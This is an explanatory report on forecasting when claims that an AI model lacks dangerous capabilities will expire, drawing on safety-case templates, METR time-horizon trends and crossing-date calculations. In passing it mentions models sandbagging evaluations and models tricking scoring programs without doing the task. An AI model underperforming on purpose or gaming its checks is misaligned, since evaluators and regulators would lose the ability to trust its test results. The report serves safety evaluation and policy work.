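# Forecasting from capability trends when a claim that an AI model is not dangerous will expire

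## Inability claims and why they expire

An inability claim is the claim that an AI model lacks the capability to cause a specified serious harm, even without safeguards. A developer might claim, for example, that its model could not help an untrained person attack a power grid, however that person used it. If the claim is true, the developer can release the model without having to show that it refuses harmful requests or that filters catch them.

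Inability claims expire because new models are usually more capable than earlier ones, and users keep finding ways to get more out of existing models. Part of this growth follows regular trends, so forecasters can try to estimate a claim's expiry date, which is when capability crosses the level where the claim stops being true. They state the estimate as a range or a probability distribution. How well they can predict this date from trends is an open question, and the answer depends on what exactly the claim covers.

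### Safety cases

Regulators and outside reviewers need to see the reasoning behind a developer's inability claim. A safety case supplies this reasoning as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and the railways have long had to write them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", for instance as a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, which can include a time limit such as two years. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

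Inability is one of several arguments a developer can make in a safety case. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, illustrate them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet (inability), because the robber is in jail (control), because the robber does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm vouches for the diamond's safety (deference). They expected developers to rely on these arguments in that order as models improve. They rated tests for dangerous capabilities as strong evidence for then-current models but weak evidence for very capable ones, since a model that could do half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

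### The cyber template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) works out a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks, a field where researchers understand fairly well how AI might help an attacker. The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The argument separates conventional attacks, which resemble past ones, from novel attacks. It covers conventional attacks by testing. Developers can't test for attacks nobody has thought of, so the template covers novel attacks by monitoring after release, with one procedure for revising the safety case and another for taking the system offline.

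The developer begins by writing down risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. For example, a technical person with no security expertise might use the system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The risk models have to cover at least the easiest attacks, because a system that cannot help with an easy attack is unlikely to help with a hard one.

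For each risk model, the developer then chooses proxy tasks, which stand in for steps of the real activity. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set tests the discovery of vulnerabilities and another tests their exploitation. Each set has a pass mark based on the measured or estimated performance of people at different skill levels working without AI. In the example, the mark is the performance of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a level above the non-expert.

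The evaluators then run the tests on the model alone, on the model with some help from an evaluator, or on human volunteers using the model. If the non-expert with the model still performs below apprentice level, the inference in the safety case is that the model could not raise a non-expert to that level in a real attack either.

Evaluators infer that a model cannot help with the real attack because it failed proxy tasks that a model able to help would have passed. This inference holds only if the proxy tasks are no harder than the steps they stand in for, the pass mark is set correctly, and the evaluators got the model to perform as well as it can. Goemans and colleagues list reasons why a step in the argument might not hold, which they call defeaters. A developer under commercial pressure has an incentive to pick tasks on which its model does badly. A hostile government may have a private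 collection of vulnerabilities and train the model on it, which the evaluators could not do. A model might also underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging, though Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 very unlikely to be capable of it.

These doubts compound when a conclusion depends on several components. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated how confident one must be in each part of a seven-component fragment of the template to be 95% confident in the whole. If the components are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, the answer is about 99.3%, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They thought such confidence very hard to reach, particularly for components that require a judgement about the future.

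Whether an inability claim will expire during deployment is a matter of judgement. For Clymer and colleagues, one premise of an inability argument is that the system will stay incapable throughout the deployment window, the period for which it operates. In an argument the size of Barrett's fragment, the developer could allow roughly a 1 in 140 chance that this premise is false.

### Thresholds, margins and elicitation

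The pass mark in the template stands in for a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which an inability claim stops being true. Companies could instead set limits on risk itself or on the computing power used for training. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, reports that most choose capability because risk is hard to estimate and training compute is a poor guide to it. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that their thresholds for cyberattacks mostly come in two versions: the model significantly helps people with limited expertise conduct sophisticated attacks, or it carries out an entire attack with no human involved. Nobody has settled how much help is "significant", so the first threshold is hard to mark on any test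 scale.

The margin is the distance between what a model can do and the threshold. If a woman can reach two metres with her feet flat on the floor, the claim that she cannot touch a five-metre ceiling has a wide margin and still holds when she stretches or jumps. The claim that she cannot reach a shelf at 2.05 metres has a thin margin, and it fails when she stands on tiptoe, even though she has not grown.

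When the margin is thin, small errors can decide whether an inability claim holds. *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the cyber template, advises that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold. Evaluators become less sure that the tests capture the real capability and that the threshold is in the right place.

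In AI testing, elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full capability, through tools, prompts, further training and computing budget. Poor elicitation makes the margin between a model's capability and a dangerous level look wider than it is.

### One model with fixed weights

The simplest inability claim concerns a single model. What people can get that model to do changes over time, even though its weights, the numbers produced by training, stay the same.

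Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques such as giving a model a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, or generating many answers and picking the best. They compared the techniques by estimating how much training compute would have produced the same improvement. For most techniques it was more than 5 times the original amount, and for some more than 20 times, while any additional training the techniques required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They took their figures from other researchers' experiments and put little weight on any single one. The survey predates models that reason at length before they answer. Users can often make those models more capable just by paying for more computation, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*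 (2025) points out.

AISI has measured how much a model's token budget affects its results in cyber tests. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the budget is the number it can use. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, at which it is predicted to succeed with a stated probability, in this case 80%. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model had a time horizon of around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and around 4 hours with 50 million.

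McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave ten models up to 50 million tokens on each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at the limit. On a set of medical questions, by contrast, a larger budget barely improved results. An attacker could easily afford a 50-million-token limit on cyber tasks, since AISI reports in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that an attempt with that limit costs around $10 on average. AISI also warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold.

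The trends that bear on this claim are therefore the rise in one model's score with its budget, the fall in the price of tokens, and the gains from new tools and training methods. A trend across successive models does not bear on it directly, because a new model's release doesn't change an older model's score. AISI measured the effects of both newer models and larger budgets in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%. For a safety case about one model, the relevant figure is the gain from a larger budget.

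McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally score higher and solve harder tasks at large budgets, so a budget that was ample for last year's model may be too small for this year's. Developers can also use a newer model to improve an older one. In one case that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, researchers trained a small model on a larger one's detailed explanations, which improved it about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

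Developers can allow for some of this growth beforehand. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a buffer for one year of expected improvement in prompts and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work as an agent), plus an allowance for further training. When improvements use up the buffer, the developer has to write a new safety case. This works only if the developer can still withdraw the model. If it has published the weights, copies will stay in circulation, so Goemans and colleagues ask for more foresight then.

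### The developer's next model

Developers also make assumptions about unfinished models. A company that expects its next model to fall short of the threshold, like its current one, may put off building the safeguards that a more dangerous model would need. The trend across successive models is the right evidence for judging this assumption, and it can be steep. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI expected the rise to continue and began to plan as though each new model could reach "High" cyber capability, the level below "Critical" in its safety rules. In effect, it stopped assuming that its next model would fall short of that level, without waiting for test results.

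OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. One way a model can meet the Critical threshold is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The announcement did not establish that Astra could do this, but it was enough to end an inability argument for Astra, because such an argument requires the developer to show that the capability is absent. The finding provided no new evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol.

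A developer in this position needs lead time, which is the time between a warning about a threshold and a model crossing it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that safeguards against severe risks can take a long time to prepare. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra within days of the test results, the night before the announcement, and paused the internal uses of the model that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. Tests of a finished model come too late to give much lead time, but an accurate forecast could give more.

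### Every model, from every developer

The broadest assumption is that no model anywhere has the capability. This matters even to a developer whose own model is harmless, because withholding a dangerous model protects the public only until somebody else offers the same capability. Whether the assumption holds can also affect where a threshold lies. Amazon's cyber threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". If other companies' models count as tools, each rival release raises Amazon's baseline.

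The relevant trend for this assumption is the capability of the best model from any developer, together with how long others take to catch up. That delay is now short. On an index of general capability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Leads at the top are also short. GPT-4 held first place for about a year from March 2023, but by Epoch AI's count the longest lead since then lasted a little over three months. The delay in cyber capability alone could be longer or shorter.

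Rankings of public models also miss the internal lead, which is how long a developer has a given capability before the public does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, 27 days after the company's first warning, and confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. The internal lead was longer than 27 days because the model existed before the warning. It was longer still for the most dangerous skills, because OpenAI planned to open advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first. A forecaster who works only from release dates would date Astra's capability to September, although OpenAI had the model by early August.

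## Measuring capability by the length of tasks a model can complete

To estimate when an inability claim will expire, forecasters need a measure that keeps rising as models improve. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks, rarely works. Epoch AI points out that bad and terrible models both score 0%, and very good and extremely good models both score 100%. A benchmark can distinguish models only when their scores fall between these extremes, and models now move through that range quickly.

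METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoids this problem by measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of tasks it can complete, expressed as the time they take humans. METR can therefore add longer tasks as models improve and still compare models from 2019 and 2026 on one chart.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A typical task might be to write a function or train a classifier. Each task has written instructions and a program that checks the result.

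METR first estimates how long each task takes a human. It pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can with the same instructions the models get. Usually about four people attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary mean is. For the 29% of current tasks with too few successes or no valid timing, METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

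These people start each task without prior context, so their times are probably longer than a professional would need for similar work in their own job, as METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements. A two-hour task is roughly what a new hire could do in two hours.

METR then connects the model to a scaffold, adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program without doing the task, and check that the token budget was large enough. This takes at least one to two weeks. METR doesn't test every model, so its chart may not include the most capable one.

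For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time, and "log" on the left is the natural logarithm. The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. The number β sets how much the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. For a given β, a more capable model has a higher α.

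On the fitted curve, the odds of success at the 50% horizon are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). At the 80% horizon the odds are 4, so the horizon is 2^((α − log 4)/β).

### A worked example

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that take a human 15 minutes, ten that take an hour and ten that take four hours, six times each. It succeeds in 48 of the 60 runs on the 15-minute tasks (80%), 30 of 60 on the one-hour tasks (50%) and 12 of 60 on the four-hour tasks (20%).

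The odds of success are 4, 1 and 1/4. Each step makes the task four times as long and divides the odds by four, so each doubling of length halves the odds. That gives β = log 2, or about 0.69. With t in minutes, α is 0.69 × log₂(60), or about 4.09. The 50% horizon is one hour and the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Real results scatter around the curve, but METR reads the horizons off it in the same way.

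Now suppose a better model comes out ten months later with a 50% horizon of four hours. The horizon has doubled twice in ten months, so the doubling time is five months. With more than two models, METR takes those that were the best at their release, plots the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates, and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR measures each model's horizon without using its release date. METR therefore found the exponential growth in the data rather than building it into the method.

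A 50% horizon describes a model's average success rate across tasks of that length, and its success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all models, Nguyen and Fithian found that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if runs had been independent.

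In the worked example, the 20% success rate at four hours could come from two tasks that the model solves every time and eight that it never solves. A developer therefore cannot infer from a one-hour horizon that the model is unable to do a dangerous four-hour task, because that task might be one of the two it solves.

### The trend from 2019 to early 2026

METR published the first version in March 2025 and found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

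METR released a second version, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different testing software, which changed the results only a little, and re-measured 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. The table gives the doubling times from both versions, with METR's intervals where it published them.

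| Period of the trend | First version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for the whole period agree partly because METR reused its old measurements of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The results differ more from 2023 onwards, where METR has new measurements. The measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. Lower horizons for the earlier models in this period and higher ones for the later models made the trend line steeper.

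METR thinks the likely reason is that the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The choice of tasks therefore affects the measured pace of progress. The new figure of 131 days lies inside the old interval, but this is less reassuring than it seems because METR calculated the interval to allow for a completely new set of tasks, and the two versions share most of their tasks.

The choice of period makes an even bigger difference. On the same 1.1 tasks, the doubling time is 196 days if the trend starts in 2019 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. Progress may have sped up, or the shorter period may have too few models to give a stable estimate.

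### Saturation

By spring 2026, the best models could do most of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. A test is saturated when the best models nearly always pass it, so their scores no longer show which is better. METR's method delays saturation but cannot avoid it, because METR can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if the model fails enough of the tasks. The longest tasks in the suite take a human about 30 hours. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

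In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives the task-length estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, the uncertainty about this one model, which METR had already tested, equals nearly 16 months of progress.

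The interval also extends a factor of 5.5 above the estimate but only about 2.3 below it, because the suite has plenty of shorter tasks to rule out a low horizon and few long ones to rule out a high one. An inability claim needs an upper limit on capability, but a saturated test mainly gives a lower limit.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the current tasks. Adding longer tasks makes the estimates more precise. The long tasks added in Time Horizon 1.1 reduced the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate in the first version to 2.3 times.

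Saturation also makes the results depend more on how the analyst fits the curve. In early 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction cut the estimated 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models.

### The November 2026 update

METR responded to saturation by publishing a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The tasks in the new suite are more open-ended and much longer than those in the old one.

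The exponential trend continued. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days). This is nearly twice as fast as the seven-month doubling time reported in March 2025. It falls between METR's estimates from Time Horizon 1.1, which were 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024.

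The second part of the update covers tasks where success depends on judgement and no program can check the answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models are improving on this work too, but from a lower level. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

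One likely reason for the difference is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers can apply it easily in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to a task like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes months to show. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to stay difficult to establish.

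A forecaster therefore has to consider what kind of work a dangerous activity involves before applying the 3.6-month figure. Finding and exploiting a software flaw resembles METR's main tasks, since the attack either works or doesn't. AISI has also measured time horizons on cyber tasks separately. An activity that depends on judgement and gives slow feedback may follow a different trend. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons at any one time differ greatly between fields. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

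### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR's method assumes that the logarithm of the time a task takes humans is a good guide to how hard the task is for AI, and that the relation is linear. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested whether it is linear using METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 models.

In their fuller statistical model, they estimate each task's difficulty from how the AI models did on it. A flexible curve, fitted to the data, relates difficulty to human time. The only restriction on its shape is that longer tasks cannot be easier on average. An AI model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve reaches a difficulty that gives the model an even chance of completing the task.

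The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check that their curve was not following noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups. They fitted the curve on four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. Both of their new statistical models did better than a version of METR's logistic fit on all 12 measures of accuracy. The gain came mostly from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. The old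 and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest AI models, so the correction changes the earlier points in the trend more than the latest ones.

They also plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 is a perfect match). METR's chart thus seems to track something real about software ability. The conversion into minutes and hours is the weaker part, and a danger threshold stated in hours depends on it.

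The same problem could return at the top of the range. Nobody knows whether the relation stays straight for tasks longer than the ones METR has used. If it is flat somewhere beyond a day, horizons will rise sharply there without much change in ability, and if it is steep, horizons will seem to stall while models keep improving. Outside software, human time can be a poor predictor of AI success. Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR found only a weak link between the two on video-understanding tasks, and that another team found the same across a broad range of economically relevant work.

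The human times are also uncertain, but METR's analysis treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, carries three sources of uncertainty through to its results: some people failed the tasks, METR timed only a few people on each task, and some times are rough estimates.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons moved much more:

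- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' intervals by 14%.
- Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. People who gave up would probably have needed longer than those who finished, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

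METR's doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. The error can still matter when forecasting a date, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced one by having more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, and the public data cannot rule this out. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, METR has underestimated the newest models the most, and the true doubling time is shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would show whether this happened.

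### Horizons at higher reliability

A 50% success rate is enough for an attacker who can easily try again. For a long operation in which one mistake would expose the attacker, the 80% horizon or something stricter is more relevant. METR also reports 80% horizons and finds that they follow a very similar trend, but their level depends on assumptions that hardly affect the 50% trend.

The first problem is that the curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) points out that getting better at long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

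Suppose we add a second model to the worked example. It does as well as the first at 15 minutes (80%) and one hour (50%), but succeeds 40% of the time at four hours instead of 20%. Although it is at least as good at every length, its 80% horizon is shorter, because fitting the better four-hour result flattens the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length. If all three lengths count equally, the 50% horizon rises from 60 to about 97 minutes while the 80% horizon falls from 15 to about 11. The similar trends at 50% and 80% are also not independent findings, since METR reads both off the same curve.

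A second problem is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A model's 80% horizon could mean the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a task of typical difficulty, or on a task picked at random, which might be unusually hard. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an analysis by Jonas Moss that allows for these differences, which changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

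A stricter standard requires several successes in a row. Zhao also cites an analysis of METR's data in which the task length at which a model succeeds on all four of four runs half the time is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. In the worked example, that length would be 5.3 times shorter if every task of a given length had the same chance of success and the runs were independent. The real reduction is smaller because a model that solves a task once tends to solve it again.

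Analysts have also tried to infer from these curves how a model's risk of failure changes during a task. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that the risk is constant for each minute the task would take a human, which would give each model a half-life. Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that the risk falls as the task goes on. Zhao proved that the curve alone cannot support that conclusion. For example, if the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a rising, constant or falling risk could have produced the same curve, given the right mix of easy and hard tasks.

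Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. In the data from METR's first version, Zhao found evidence against a constant or falling risk for five leading models, but only under assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. With the Time Horizon 1.1 data, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The worked example's curve puts the 99% horizon at about 36 seconds, far below the shortest task the imaginary model attempted. METR expects horizons at high reliability to show a similar trend to the 50% horizon. Even if they do, forecasting the 99% horizon also requires a starting value, which nobody has measured.

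### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The main alternative, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, doesn't use the time tasks take people. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes its statistical method, which links benchmarks through models that have been tested on more than one of them. If a model from 2024 has been tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a newer, harder one, its two scores show how much harder the new one is. The method assigns each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, chosen to best reproduce all the benchmark results. When one benchmark saturates, harder ones extend the scale.

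Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, above that trend, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. A steady rise in points is consistent with METR's exponential trend. In METR's formula, a model's ability corresponds to the logarithm of its horizon, so each equal gain in ability multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

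Progress appears to have sped up on this scale too. METR used the index in a separate assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at about twice the rate of the preceding year and a half, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Epoch AI had earlier found acceleration on three measures of capability, but noted that all three lean towards programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted and where answers are easy to check. Progress had not sped up in the same way on another benchmark, where models had no external tools, though there was too little early data to be confident.

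The index covers more kinds of work than METR's tasks and depends less on any one test, but its scores have no meaning outside the index. A 40-hour horizon gives at least a rough idea of what a model can do, while a score of 174 only places it relative to other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested models at the top of the index on Epoch AI's real tasks and found that even they fell short of the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

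A model with a higher overall score can also be weaker at a particular skill. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares two leading models using Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics and was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, but it scored 164 in software engineering, while Fable scored 167. For a claim that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks, the software engineering score is probably a better guide than the overall index.

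## Turning a trend into an expiry date

A forecaster who knows the current time horizon and the doubling time can calculate when the horizon will reach any given level. If that level is the capability threshold of an inability claim, the result is an estimate of the claim's expiry date. The calculation is simple, but it is harder to say how far off the estimate might be and which date in the range of plausible dates a developer should act on.

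### The crossing date

Call the current horizon H₀, its date t₀ and the doubling time d. If the trend continues, the horizon at a later date t is:

H(t) = H₀ · 2^((t − t₀)/d)

The crossing date t* is the date on which H(t) equals the threshold H*. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives:

t* = t₀ + d · log₂(H*/H₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left before the threshold, and each doubling takes a time d.

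For example, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes. METR's *Evaluation reports* dates this evaluation to 19 November 2025. METR also judged that a model with a 20-hour horizon would still be too weak to cause the catastrophes it was considering, so 20 hours can serve as H*. This choice is cautious because a model that crosses 20 hours may still be harmless, even though METR's argument no longer covers it.

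Twenty hours is 7.4 times 2 hours 42 minutes, or 2.9 doublings. In its original paper, METR gave two possible doubling times, seven months for the whole trend since 2019 and four months for the more recent part. The table applies both, first to METR's central estimate and then to the upper end of its interval. The last column subtracts two months because the trend is based on release dates, and models exist internally before they are released.

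| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Time to 20 hours | Crossing date | After a two-month internal lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2h42m | 7 months | 20 months | July 2027 | May 2027 |
| 2h42m | 4 months | 11.6 months | November 2026 | September 2026 |
| 5h50m | 7 months | 12.4 months | December 2026 | October 2026 |
| 5h50m | 4 months | 7.1 months | June 2026 | April 2026 |

All four rows come from one test of one model, yet the crossing dates span 13 months. The earliest date for OpenAI's internal models is only about five months after the evaluation.

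### How far off the date can be

Write x for log₂(H*/H₀), the number of doublings left. A small error in the doubling time shifts the crossing date by x times that error, because the error recurs at every doubling. A small error in x shifts the date by d times that error. If the errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

Var(t*) ≈ x² · Var(d) + d² · [Var(log₂ H₀) + Var(log₂ H*)]

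When the threshold is only a few doublings away, the pace of progress has little effect on the expiry date, and most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing exactly how capable the models are or where the threshold lies. Uncertainty about the pace dominates when the threshold is far away, because any error in the doubling time is repeated for each remaining doubling. A factor-of-two error in today's horizon shifts the expiry date by one doubling time, however distant the threshold is.

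The example shows when error in the pace overtakes error in the starting estimate. The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max extends a factor of 2.16 on each side of the estimate, which is a standard deviation of about 0.57 doublings. METR (2026) gives a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days on the old tasks, with an interval from 129 to 211 days. That is 5.4 months, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 months.

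Suppose for now that the threshold is exactly 20 hours. Uncertainty about the pace then contributes 2.9 × 0.7, or 2.0 months, and uncertainty about the current horizon contributes 5.4 × 0.57, or 3.1 months. Together they give a standard deviation of 3.7 months. The central estimate is 15.7 months after the evaluation, in March 2027, and the 95% interval runs from August 2026 to October 2027.

Uncertainty about the pace and uncertainty about the current horizon would contribute equally for a threshold of roughly 60 hours, which is about 4.5 doublings away. For a threshold ten doublings away, uncertainty about the pace would contribute nearly 7 months, while uncertainty about the current horizon would still contribute 3.1 months.

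The threshold is uncertain too. If it could be a factor of two higher or lower, the standard deviation rises from 3.7 to 4.6 months. For a threshold this close, a developer would gain more from better tests and a better-founded threshold than from a more precise estimate of the trend.

The formula probably makes the date look more certain than it is. METR estimates both the current horizon and the doubling time from the same tasks. If those tasks suit newer models, the horizon looks too long and the doubling time too short, and both errors make the crossing date too early. The formula leaves this out because it treats the errors as independent. It also assumes a single doubling time, but using four months instead of seven moves the date by almost nine months, more than twice the standard deviation.

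METR's intervals also leave out the uncertainty that comes from some choices in the analysis. In March 2026, METR varied two of these choices for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon it had estimated at 11 hours 59 minutes. The estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes with only tasks METR had never published, and to 7 hours 38 minutes with an adjustment for noise in the human times. Both changes together gave 5 hours 20 minutes, which is 1.2 doublings below the original estimate, or almost five months at a four-month doubling time.

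These alternatives mostly lower the horizon, which postpones the crossing date. They stay within METR's very wide published interval, and METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. In METR's note on the limits of the method, one of its main authors warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

### Choosing a date to act on

The central estimate is a poor expiry date for a safety claim. If the forecast is well calibrated, there is an even chance that the claim becomes false before that date. Setting the date too late is also a worse mistake than setting it too early, because the developer may run or release a dangerous model without safeguards, rather than just building safeguards or repeating tests sooner than it needed to.

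A developer should therefore choose an early percentile of t*. The forecast gives a 2.5% chance that the threshold will be crossed before the 2.5th percentile date. In the example, that date is 8.5 months after the evaluation, compared with 15.7 months for the median. The stricter limit of about 1 in 140 from Barrett and colleagues' seven-component argument gives 6.7 months, though the normal distribution used to calculate this is least reliable for such rare outcomes.

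The developer then has to subtract two periods. One is the internal lead, L, because a dangerous model can do harm inside the company or be stolen from it before release. The other is the time needed to prepare safeguards, P. If t_p is the chosen early percentile, work on the safeguards has to start by:

t_p − L − P

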